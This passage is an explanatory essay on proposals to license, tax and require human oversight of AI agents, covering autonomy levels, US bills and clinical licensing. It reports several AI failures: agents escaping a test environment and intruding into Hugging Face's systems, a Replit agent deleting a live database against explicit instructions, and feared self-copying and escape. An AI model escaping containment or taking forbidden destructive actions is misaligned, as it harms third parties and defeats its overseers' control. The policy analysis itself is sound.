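# Licensing, taxing and human oversight of AI agents: the arguments for and against

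## AI agents and three ways to regulate them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, accounts or machines, with limited human direction. Agents write and run computer code, answer customers, change business records and buy things. Most run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Because agents act, their mistakes have direct consequences, sometimes for people who never chose to deal with one, so lawmakers and researchers have proposed special rules. The three most common proposals are a license to put an agent to work, a tax on agents' payments or on the computing they use, and a duty to keep a human in charge. Critics worry about cost and lost innovation, and many would rather make people pay for harm after their agents cause it.

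### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small grocery asks an AI system to restock coffee for under $600, with delivery by Friday. A chatbot would reply with advice and perhaps a list of wholesalers, and the owner would do the rest. An agent would use the shop's sales records to work out how much coffee to buy. It would compare prices and delivery dates on several wholesalers' websites, fill in one wholesaler's order form and pay from an account the owner has connected. Then it would enter the delivery in the stock records.

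The language model does only part of this. At each step it receives a description of the task and what has happened so far, and produces text that names the next action. Ordinary software, which developers call scaffolding, carries out that action and returns the result to the model. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, treats this software as a typical difference between agents and chatbots. Nobody programs the steps from instruction to purchase in advance, so the same instruction can lead to a different purchase on a different day, and testers cannot try every possible sequence of steps.

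*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial close to this example. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, put Claude in charge of an office vending machine, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for the specialty drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the machine lost money. A second trial, with newer models and another agent acting as "CEO", went much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, however, the same system gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000.

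Models have improved a good deal since then, but their shopping results remain uneven. In the fall of 2026 the payment company Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. The agents bought, or at least suggested, something that suited the shopper on only 57% of the trips, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

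Economists and lawyers knew of this problem long before the software existed. A broker or real estate agent acts for someone else, called the principal, and may do the job in a way the principal would not have chosen. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) proposes viewing AI agents the same way, as intermediaries that work with incomplete information and can go wrong without anyone intending it, but on a far larger scale. The grocer sees a receipt for coffee but will find it much harder to tell whether the agent passed over a better offer.

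### Levels of autonomy

How much the grocer takes part depends on the design of the agent. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role:

- **Operator.** The grocer plans the purchase and calls on the agent for help, for example to summarize a price list.
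- **Collaborator.** The grocer and the agent divide the work, and the grocer can take over any part of it.
- **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, and asks the grocer for preferences and comments along the way.
- **Approver.** The agent works alone until it reaches a step that needs consent, such as the payment.
- **Observer.** The agent does everything, and the grocer watches.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, and can let a weak one run alone on a simple, narrow task. A law can therefore limit autonomy, for example by requiring human approval, without in effect banning capable agents. However, the limit may remove much of the time saving that made the agents worth having.

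They also separate an agent's autonomy from its reach, meaning what it can access. An agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but little reach. Capping the coffee-buying agent's budget or restricting it to approved suppliers is therefore another way to contain it. OpenAI's Wallet, which Wahba dates to November 2026, already lets agents pay through American Express, Visa and Mastercard within limits that the customer sets.

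### How widely people use agents

The best figures on business use come from a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. McKinsey defined agents as AI systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organizations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling meant that they had moved past experiments and pilots. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%.

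The share scaling agents is smaller within any single business function. It is highest in IT, at 12%, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%, and lowest in manufacturing, at 3%. About a fifth of respondents also said that AI operating costs had constrained their use of AI, so cost already limits use at some firms before any tax. These costs include the price of tokens, the small units of text or data in which AI companies measure and bill usage.

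Consumers have hardly begun to let agents buy for them. Agents placed about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders in 2026, or 0.016%, even though most shoppers used AI to help them choose, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). Lack of trust seems to be part of the reason. In a Visa survey of 2,065 US consumers, 72% had used an AI assistant, but 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them (Bacudo, 2026, *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*). That share rose to 61% when the question named Visa as the company managing the transaction, but Visa published the survey and has an interest in that answer.

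The grocery example therefore resembles what people picture when they debate agents more than what most agents now do. Agents do much of their work inside companies, on code and internal records, without making payments. A tax on agents' purchases would at present raise almost nothing from consumers and would not apply to this internal work.

### The parties, and where a rule could reach them

Several companies stand behind the order for coffee, and a regulator could address any of them.

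| Party | Role in the example | Where a rule could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trained the language model | License for the model; tax on the tokens it sells |
| Agent provider | Added the scaffolding and sells the finished agent | License for the company or the product; duty to build in an approval step |
| Deployer | The grocery, which puts the agent to work | Permit to use the agent; duty to approve or monitor its actions |
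| Principal | The grocery again, since the agent buys on its behalf | Spending limits; responsibility for the contract |
| Counterparty | The wholesaler that receives the order | Duty to check that someone has registered the agent |
| Payment company | Moves the money | Collection of a tax on each payment |

The deployer and the principal can be different parties. If a delivery platform ran the agent for hundreds of small shops, the platform would be the deployer and each shop would be a principal.

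Knowledge is spread unevenly along this chain. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model providers have the most technical expertise but cannot fully foresee the risks that arise once another company gives the model tools and a place to work. Deployers know the setting but depend on what the companies above them disclose. If the agent orders 600 bags of coffee when the shop needed 60, it may be unclear whether the model misread the sales records, the scaffolding filled in the form wrongly, the instruction was vague, or the wholesaler's page was confusing. Lawyers call this the problem of "many hands", and Interface expects it to get worse as agents delegate tasks to other agents.

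### Licenses, registration and certificates

A license is an authority's permission to do something that is otherwise illegal, and the authority can refuse or withdraw it. A license for a *model* would apply before anyone builds an agent on it. Few companies would need one, but the authority would have to judge the model before anyone knows what tools it will have or what tasks it will do. A license for a *provider* would resemble a banking license. The authority would examine the company's staff, controls and finances, and the company could then sell many products. A license for an *agent* would cover one product or one use, for instance any agent that can spend more than a certain sum. This kind would regulate potentially harmful actions most directly, but it would also produce the most license applications.

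Registration is weaker because it records who answers for an agent without anyone first judging that the agent is safe. A certificate is an independent body's statement that a product meets some standard or behaves in some way. Feng and colleagues suggest that third parties issue "autonomy certificates" to tell other developers, and other agents, how an agent behaves. A wholesaler could then take orders only from agents certified to operate at the approver level.

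Licensing, certification and registration are easiest to tell apart by what happens to a company that fails to qualify. It can't sell its agent without a license, but it can sell without a certificate, though probably to fewer customers. If the law makes the certificate compulsory, it works much like a license. Registration doesn't require a company to pass a safety test.

No major jurisdiction appears to have a general license for AI agents. The EU's AI Act requires checks before sale, but most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" uses, and many agents fall outside that category. US bills that would require approval of advanced models have not become law. People tend to propose licenses, taxes and human control separately. Advocates of licensing mostly fear large-scale harm from the most capable systems, while advocates of taxation are usually concerned about public revenue, jobs or excessive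 automated activity. Advocates of human control want someone to be able to catch a mistake and answer for it.

### Taxes and human control

A transaction tax applies to each payment or trade. On a $580 coffee order, a flat tax might be 25 cents, and a 0.1% tax would be 58 cents. A flat tax most burdens small, frequent purchases, which agents can make in large numbers at little cost.

A token tax is based on the number or the price of the tokens an AI provider sells. An agent that reads the pages of ten wholesalers uses many more tokens than one that reads a single page, so the tax rises as an agent compares more options, whether or not it buys anything. A tax on the number of tokens raises the cost of cheap models by a larger percentage than that of expensive ones, while a tax on their price raises both by the same percentage. A tax on AI companies' revenue is simpler to collect but only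 loosely related to what any particular agent does.

Human control has two main forms. With human approval (often called "human in the loop"), a person must agree before an action takes effect. With human monitoring ("human on the loop"), a person watches the agent at work and can stop or correct it. If the grocer is busy and does nothing, an agent that needs approval won't order the coffee, while a monitored agent will, even if the order contains a mistake. A rule can also require approval only for certain actions, such as payments above $200 or irreversible changes, or accept a single approval of the whole plan at the start.

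Companies today do not always require human approval for what AI agents do. In an August 2026 survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat, 56% of respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents said they already allowed some changes to live software based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, interprets the fall from 75% in July as growing caution. A drop of 19 percentage points in one month is unlikely to reflect a real change in company policy. Both months' figures suggest that most of these firms either skip human review for some changes or plan to.

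### Before and after harm, and who bears the cost

Licenses and approval duties apply before harm occurs, so they can prevent it, but they also burden people whose agents would never have caused any. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, applies afterward. Interface describes two main forms of liability. Under negligence, an injured person must generally show that someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Under strict liability, which courts usually reserve for abnormally dangerous activities, the responsible party pays even if it was careful. The brief would base the division of liability on the agent's autonomy. The user would answer for most of what a closely supervised agent does, and responsibility would shift toward developers as the user's control shrinks. Under either form, a victim has to notice the harm and trace it to someone, but people do not always know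 they have dealt with an agent.

The economic argument for intervening at all is that an activity can impose costs on others, which economists call negative externalities. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless agent duplicates one order in a hundred, and each duplicate costs the wholesaler $40 to sort out, an average of 40 cents per order. A careful agent makes no such mistakes but costs the grocery 10 cents more per order to run. If the grocery chooses the careless agent, it saves 10 cents per order and the wholesaler loses an average of 40, so the two together are 30 cents worse off.

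A corrective tax, one set to equal the harm, would add 40 cents to each order from the careless agent and make the careful one cheaper. A tax of 40 cents on every agent's orders would leave the gap between the two at 10 cents, and a grocery that went on using agents would still pick the careless one. Liability of $40 per mistake has the same average effect as the corrective tax if wholesalers claim for every mistake. If they claim for only one in five, the grocery expects to pay 8 cents per order, which is less than the 10 cents it saves by using the careless agent. A licensing authority could refuse the careless agent outright if its tests revealed the fault. Human approval might catch the duplicates too, but a minute of checking by someone who earns $20 an hour costs 33 cents, more than three times the extra cost of the careful agent.

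The wholesaler could also solve the problem without government action by charging a fee for returns. Such contracts protect counterparties much better than they protect strangers, such as a person whose private data an agent leaks. When the company running the agent bears the loss, as Anthropic did with the metal cubes, there is no external cost to correct, and the company has a strong reason to fix the agent.

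## The case for licensing agents before they are deployed

A wholesaler that loses $40 on a duplicate coffee order can bill the grocery, but supporters of licensing start from harms that money can't repair. When an agent leaks a patient's medical records, nobody can make them private again. If an agent helps someone build a biological weapon, the people killed can't be compensated, and whoever ran the agent probably couldn't afford the damages anyway. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organizations warned that the leading AI systems carry a serious risk of catastrophe and might even threaten humanity's survival (ARI, 2026). Courts can do nothing after an existential catastrophe, so any rule against one has to work beforehand.

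Software is also easier to copy than most dangerous products. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, and that other people may copy or steal the model before anyone has found a remedy. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it as a carmaker would recall a car with bad brakes.

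Supporters also point to how little the public knows about AI systems. In its letter, ARI complains that neither the public nor lawmakers have real insight into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. Under ordinary liability, an injured person has to force this information out of a company through a lawsuit, after the injury. Under licensing, the company must produce its evidence first and can't sell until someone has accepted it. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, made this point when she helped announce a bill in November 2026, saying that AI companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

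Finally, an authority can revoke a license. A company can pay a fine and leave the agent running, but revoking the license stops the agent. The authority can do this after only a near miss. Revocation works well for an agent that runs on its provider's servers, but badly for an open-weight model, because copies keep running wherever people have installed them.

Many supporters add that technology companies have already had a chance to regulate themselves. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, points to social media as a case where Congress failed by leaving companies alone. That is a decent argument for binding rules, but not for licenses in particular. In its letter, for instance, ARI asks for mandatory government standards and independent audits but not a license.

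### When prior permission beats payment afterward

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked when society should set safety rules in advance and when it should let people choose their own precautions and make them pay for any harm they cause. His answer depends on four conditions.

The case for regulating in advance is stronger when the people who cause harm cannot pay for all of it, because they will ignore the part they can't pay. It is also stronger when they are likely to escape a lawsuit, for example because the harm is spread thinly over many victims or appears years later. The case for liability is stronger when the people running an activity understand its risks and the cost of precautions better than an authority does. Liability is also usually cheaper to administer, since courts act only when harm occurs,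 while an authority must deal with every operator, including the harmless ones.

An operator that couldn't pay for all the harm its agent might cause has less reason to prevent it. Suppose an operator with $100,000 in assets runs an agent that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 million in harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the operator can't lose more than $100,000, so its expected liability is only $100. If a precaution that costs $2,000 would remove the risk, taking it would leave society $8,000 better off but the operator $1,900 worse off, so a self-interested operator would skip it.

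Raising the damages doesn't help, because a court would collect $100,000 whether it ordered the operator to pay $10 million or $100 million. In general, an operator buys a precaution only if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the smaller of the harm and the operator's assets. Here, the operator would need at least $2 million in assets before the precaution paid for itself. A licensing authority can instead make the precaution a condition of running the agent.

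Even an operator that can pay damages may take too little care, because victims may fail to claim, as with the duplicate coffee orders. If the operator had $10 million but victims traced the harm to it only one time in ten, its expected liability would be $1,000, and it would still skip the $2,000 precaution.

The calculation so far assumes that the authority knows which operators are dangerous. Suppose 100 operators apply, of whom 10 run the 1-in-1,000 risk and the other 90 run a risk of one in a million. If the authority can't tell them apart and orders all of them to take the precaution, they spend $200,000 to prevent about $101,000 in expected harm. The order would be worthwhile only if at least 20 of the 100 were dangerous. If the authority had an accurate test that cost $300 per applicant, testing everyone would cost $30,000 and precautions for the dangerous 10 would cost $20,000, for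 a total of $50,000 to prevent $100,000 in expected harm. Much of the case for licensing therefore depends on a cheap and accurate test, and agents are hard to test because the same instruction can produce different actions on different days.

Shavell's framework also somewhat weakens the argument that agents should be licensed because developers know far more about them than the public does. In his framework, an operator's superior knowledge is normally a reason to prefer liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the person best placed to make it. Supporters of licensing can reply that a developer has little reason to use what it knows if it will not bear the full loss, and that the government sometimes knows more than the developer, most obviously about weapons, where much of the relevant information is secret. Neither reply seems very strong for everyday business software.

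The companies that train the most capable models have billions of dollars, unlike the operator with $100,000, so only enormous harms would exceed what they can pay. A company worth $100 billion that risks causing $1 trillion in harm expects to pay at most a tenth of it. The small firm in the example is more like a business that buys a ready-made agent and connects it to something important. Shavell's argument can support licensing both kinds of company, but for different reasons, and the main bills in Congress cover only the large companies.

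### From Altman's testimony to the bills of 2026

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, brought AI licensing into American politics on May 16, 2023, when he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety standards that would include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet.

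In September of that year, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and Republican, published a framework that included licensing by an independent oversight body. The licensing would cover sophisticated general-purpose models and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

Licensing later lost support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts OpenAI's earlier open support for licensing with a later federal government that worried about overregulation and actively opposed state rules on advanced models. Altman also changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

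Hawley and Blumenthal then proposed a narrower bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would have set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers would have had to submit systems above a threshold of computing power to the program before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's stated purpose was to give Congress empirical data for later decisions, which makes it closer to a testing requirement than to a license that depends on passing the test.

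Work on AI legislation in Congress sped up sharply in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a legal duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to the date on the release carried by Targeted News Service.

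### What MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER would require

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI draft and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ a good deal in what happens before a model is released.

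| Proposal | Who needs permission | What evaluators examine | Who can refuse or stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models, before release | The model, through independent verification organizations | The federal government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers must meet federal standards before internal or external deployment | The model, through government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |
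| FRONTIER Act | Nobody, in the ordinary course | The largest developers' safety plans and precautions, through independent verification organizations | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |

The MONITOR Act is the only proposal that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. They say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, so it may change less than it seems to.

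The SAFE AI draft comes close to a license. Government staff would work inside AI companies and test models against federal standards before the companies use them internally and before they release them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Shavell would probably approve of combining regulation with liability, since he concluded that neither is enough alone. The draft's weakness is that, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, by which time developers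 may have replaced their models several times.

The FRONTIER Act relies on disclosure and emergency powers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, the July version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who trains such a model would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework, an annual audit and an entry in a public registry. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would have to hire an independent verification organization to assess them continuously. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Representative Franklin, a cosponsor, praised this targeting because it leaves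 startups alone.

The July bill's licensing requirement applies to the verification organizations. They would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A single incident counts as catastrophic if it causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, and a model contributes in certain ways, such as by helping with a weapon or evading its developer's control. A verifier that considered such a risk imminent would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. If the developer contested the order, the Secretary would have to justify it.

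This last rule is the practical difference between an emergency power and a license. If officials are short of staff or can't decide, a model that needs a license stays off the market, while a model under the July FRONTIER Act goes on sale. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a largely favorable commentary from the Canary Institute, lists several reasons officials could end up doing nothing. The duty to refer dangers to the Secretary would cover roughly five companies, nobody would have to act on a referral, and the new office would have no investigative powers or money of its own. A licensing office without money would instead delay safe products.

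The revised version of FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. The SAFE AI draft is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

All three measures regulate models and the companies that make them, and none would license agents themselves. If the grocery's coffee-buying agent ran on an approved model, neither the grocery nor the company that added the scaffolding would need further permission. Such rules don't cover the stage when someone gives a model a bank account, access to patient records or the ability to change live software. A model that passed every laboratory test may still be dangerous with the wrong tools, and a weak model far below any threshold can lose a great deal of money.

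### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that an AI company was testing got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. The incident became politically important because it affected a company other than the one running the test. Hugging Face published its account of the incident, and the AI company published its own five days later.

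The FRONTIER Act arrived in the same period. *Congress moves at tech pace* says AI oversight had been somewhere between a fringe issue and a bargaining chip only a week before. The sponsors had already been revising a longer discussion draft for seven weeks, so the incident can't have produced the bill, but it seems to have made people take the nearly finished text more seriously. That effect lasted. ARI's letter in September cited models escaping human oversight, and in November Jacobs complained of companies whose models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

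A license for released products would not have prevented the incident, because the company was running the agents internally and had nothing to submit for approval. The MONITOR Act appears to have the same gap, since it requires approval only before release. The gap is serious for anyone concerned mainly with the most capable systems, because developers use these internally before they sell them.

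The SAFE AI draft reaches further because it covers internal deployment. But a developer has to run a model to test it, so the model could escape before anyone decides whether to approve it. Government evaluators on the premises might have insisted on better containment, but approval of the finished model would have come too late to prevent the intrusion. The July FRONTIER Act would probably have required the company to report a loss of control within 72 hours, and the Secretary could have suspended internal use if the incident revealed an imminent catastrophic risk, but both steps would have come after the intrusion.

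To prevent an accident of this sort, a license would have to cover training and testing, much as governments control which laboratories may handle dangerous pathogens before there is any product to approve. Altman's 2023 proposal to license any "effort" above a certain level of capability could have covered that. The drawback is that officials would then be supervising research, where it is much harder to say in advance what a company will do.

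### Agents that spend money or sign contracts

Regulators could license agents by task instead of by model. The idea is older than today's agents. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) for a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with drugs. A task license would depend on what the agent is allowed to do, not on the size of its model. Spending money and signing contracts are obvious candidates for licensing because they bind the principal and immediately affect other people.

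People who do comparable work for others often need a license, as real estate brokers and insurance agents do in the United States. The company that sells or runs an AI agent would presumably apply for its license. The licensing authority could test whether the agent exceeds its budget, places the same order twice, or is fooled by a fraudulent website. It could then issue a license with conditions, such as a limit on the value of any contract, and suspend the license if complaints accumulated.

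Shavell's conditions show fairly exactly where such a license would be useful. Suppose the grocery has $100,000 in assets and its payment company caps the agent's total spending at $600. The grocery can easily cover that amount and the wholesaler knows whom to bill, so a license would add little. If the cap instead applies to each order and the agent can place 1,000 orders before anyone notices, the possible loss is $600,000, which the grocery can't cover. A sensible threshold would therefore depend on the total an agent can commit compared with what its operator can pay, much more than on the size of a single purchase.

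Contracts need more care than purchases because a signature can create obligations far larger than the agent's spending limit. An agent that can spend only $600 might still sign a five-year lease. A license could reduce this risk by limiting the types of contract an agent may sign, but so could a rule that contracts above a certain value are not binding until a person confirms them.

Requiring a license for every agent that can pay for something looks hard to justify. Most losses from bad purchases are financial, traceable and small, and liability works best for such losses. The case for licensing is much stronger for agents that control large sums on behalf of people with few assets, or that deal with thousands of strangers who would each lose too little to sue.

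States would be the natural place to try licensing agents in the US, because they issue most professional licenses. Even the July FRONTIER Act, which would have blocked new state rules on several aspects of frontier safety, would have let states regulate how people and companies use and deploy AI.

### Clinical AI and the licensing of doctors

The most developed proposals for licensing AI by task come from medicine. In the US, the FDA reviews many AI tools as medical devices. It examines a product for a stated use, such as finding signs of a stroke on a scan, and the maker must return to the agency for significant changes. This process suits a tool that does one thing, but it fits badly with an agent that takes a patient's history, orders a test, suggests a diagnosis and adjusts a prescription, all in a conversation that no one can script in advance.

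Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, suggest using the licensing of clinicians as a model. A medical board requires training and examinations, followed by a period of supervised practice, rather than approving each decision a doctor might make. Afterward, it can investigate complaints and suspend the license. An AI system could similarly show its competence in tests, then work under a doctor's supervision, and then handle a defined range of cases with less supervision. Utah's AI prescribing pilots already try something similar on a small scale.

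The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress from Representative David Schweikert, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. The system itself would need permission from both the FDA, which would judge the technology, and the state, which would decide whether to let it prescribe. Unlike MONITOR, the bill would license a particular use of AI, and it would apply however small the underlying model was.

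The comparison with doctors is attractive because medical licensing ties a doctor's freedom to demonstrated performance and gives patients somewhere to complain. Medicine also fits Shavell's conditions better than shopping does. Some medical injuries are permanent, and many never lead to a claim because patients often can't tell a bad decision from bad luck.

But a doctor's license works largely because the doctor is a person. An examination tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and boards can rely on it because people who pass have usually learned the rest through years of training. Language models have passed medical examinations since 2023 while making mistakes that no medical student would make, so a board can infer less from a model's good score. A doctor also changes little from month to month, whereas a company can replace the model behind a clinical agent overnight, and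 the board would have to decide whether the new version keeps the license. If every update required a new period of supervised practice, companies would delay improvements, including safety fixes.

Suspending an agent also differs from suspending a doctor. A bad doctor harms only their own patients, and a board that suspends one leaves the rest of the profession at work. A faulty clinical agent may repeat its fault with every patient in the state, which is a strong reason to have the power to stop it. But if a million people depended on that agent, stopping it would cut off their care the same day, and the board might hesitate longer than it would over one doctor. In September 2026, Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, also objected to the clinical version of licensing in *JAMA Health Forum*.

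## The case for requiring human oversight

A licensing authority decides whether an agent may start work, while an oversight requirement keeps a person involved afterward, either to approve the agent's actions or to monitor them and intervene. Supporters want this person to catch errors and stop irreversible actions. How well that works depends on how often the person notices that something is wrong. Supporters also argue that someone should be accountable for what an agent does and that people should make certain decisions about other people, and these two arguments can hold even if overseers miss most mistakes.

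### Catching errors and stopping irreversible actions

Checking an agent's work takes time, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm. The careless coffee-buying agent's duplicates cost the wholesaler an average of 40 cents per order, and a minute of checking costs 33 cents. A reviewer who caught fewer than about five in six duplicates would cost more than they saved. In general, approval is worthwhile when the error rate, times the share of errors the reviewer catches, times the average loss per error, exceeds the cost of one check.

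Human review is easier to justify for irreversible actions because the losses are larger. If an agent wrongly destroys a customer's records once in 1,000 attempts, and each mistake costs $10,000, the expected loss is $10 per attempt. A review that costs 33 cents pays for itself even if the reviewer catches only one in 30 of these mistakes. This is a good argument for requiring human approval of deletions, large payments and signatures, but a weak one for requiring approval of everything an agent does.

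Making an agent's actions reversible is sometimes better than requiring a person to approve them. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing without permission. An approval step for deletions would probably have prevented this. But Lemkin restored the data, and Replit responded in part by separating test databases from live ones, which protects customers even when no one is monitoring the agent.

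### Someone to answer for the decision

Liability can make a company pay for an agent's mistake without anyone having to explain it. People harmed by a decision often want someone to explain it and reconsider it, as well as money. An overseer who missed the mistake at the time can still do both when the complaint arrives. Overseers who know they may have to defend an agent's decisions also have a reason to set the agent up carefully.

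The person who answers for the agent may have had no real control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called such people "moral crumple zones" in a 2019 article of that name, because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A hospital could buy an AI system, press its doctors to use it, and then blame the doctor who followed its advice.

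A California bill, AB 2575, would have addressed this problem by protecting clinicians who override AI advice and limiting defendants' ability to escape liability by pointing to a clinician's failure to override it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to rule on clinical standards, and did not discuss the liability provision. His objection is reasonable, but without some such protection, clinicians who have the legal right to disagree with an AI system may still be afraid to do so.

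### Decisions that people should make

Some supporters of oversight think a person should decide whether to fire a worker or imprison a defendant even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgment. A judge could one day be a defendant, but an AI system couldn't. Joy Alafia, who heads California's association of marriage and family therapists, made a related argument about therapy. In a statement published by Senator Padilla's office, she said that clients put "their trust in the human on the other side of that conversation".

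This principle can lead to more wrong decisions. If officials would get 50 of an agency's 1,000 benefit claims wrong and an agent only 20, requiring officials to decide would produce 30 more wrong decisions, some of which would leave people unable to pay their rent. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq was skeptical for similar reasons and suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. One compromise is to let the agent decide and allow everyone to appeal to a person. If 50 claimants appealed, officials could study those cases properly, but people who didn't know they had been wronged would get no help.

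The arguments from answerability and for human decisions both require the overseer to make a real decision, but not to be good at spotting errors. A recruiter might read an application attentively and still miss that the agent had misread a date. The recruiter could still explain the choice, and a person would have judged the applicant. If the recruiter instead approved 400 rejections in one minute, the applicants would get neither an explanation nor a person's judgment. Evidence that overseers catch few errors therefore weakens the case for oversight as quality control much more than it weakens these two arguments, while evidence that overseers don't really look would weaken all three.

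### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face went further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels, its output determines which path the program takes, then which tools it uses and how, then whether it takes another step. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code without limits set in advance by a developer.

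Mitchell and colleagues examine values including accuracy, privacy, safety and security, and conclude that the risks to people rise as people give up control. One reason is that errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself has only a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. An agent with wider access can also do more damage if someone hijacks it. Mitchell and colleagues accept that less autonomous agents can be useful, and recommend clear levels of autonomy, reliable means of human control and ways to verify that agents stay within their limits.

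Supporters' most striking example is from 1980, when American warning computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Officers compared the warning with other systems, found no sign of an attack, and stood down. A fully automatic response might have started a nuclear war. But the officers had independent evidence and a few minutes to consult it, and an overseer who sees only the agent's own account of its work has neither.

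The example is a convincing argument against giving an agent control of nuclear weapons, but Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion is much broader. Showing that risk rises with autonomy does not show that it exceeds the benefit for every task. An agent that writes and runs its own code in a sealed test environment can do little harm while it stays there. Coding agents that work this way are now common commercial products, so a ban would have to depend on the limits placed on the agent and how well they work. Such limits don't always work, as Hugging Face itself learned from the intrusion of July 2026.

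### Article 14 and an agent that screens job applicants

The best-known oversight duty is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems, including those used in recruitment. Suppose a company gives 400 job applications to an agent, which reads them, asks each applicant some questions by chat, invites 20 people to interviews and emails rejections to the rest.

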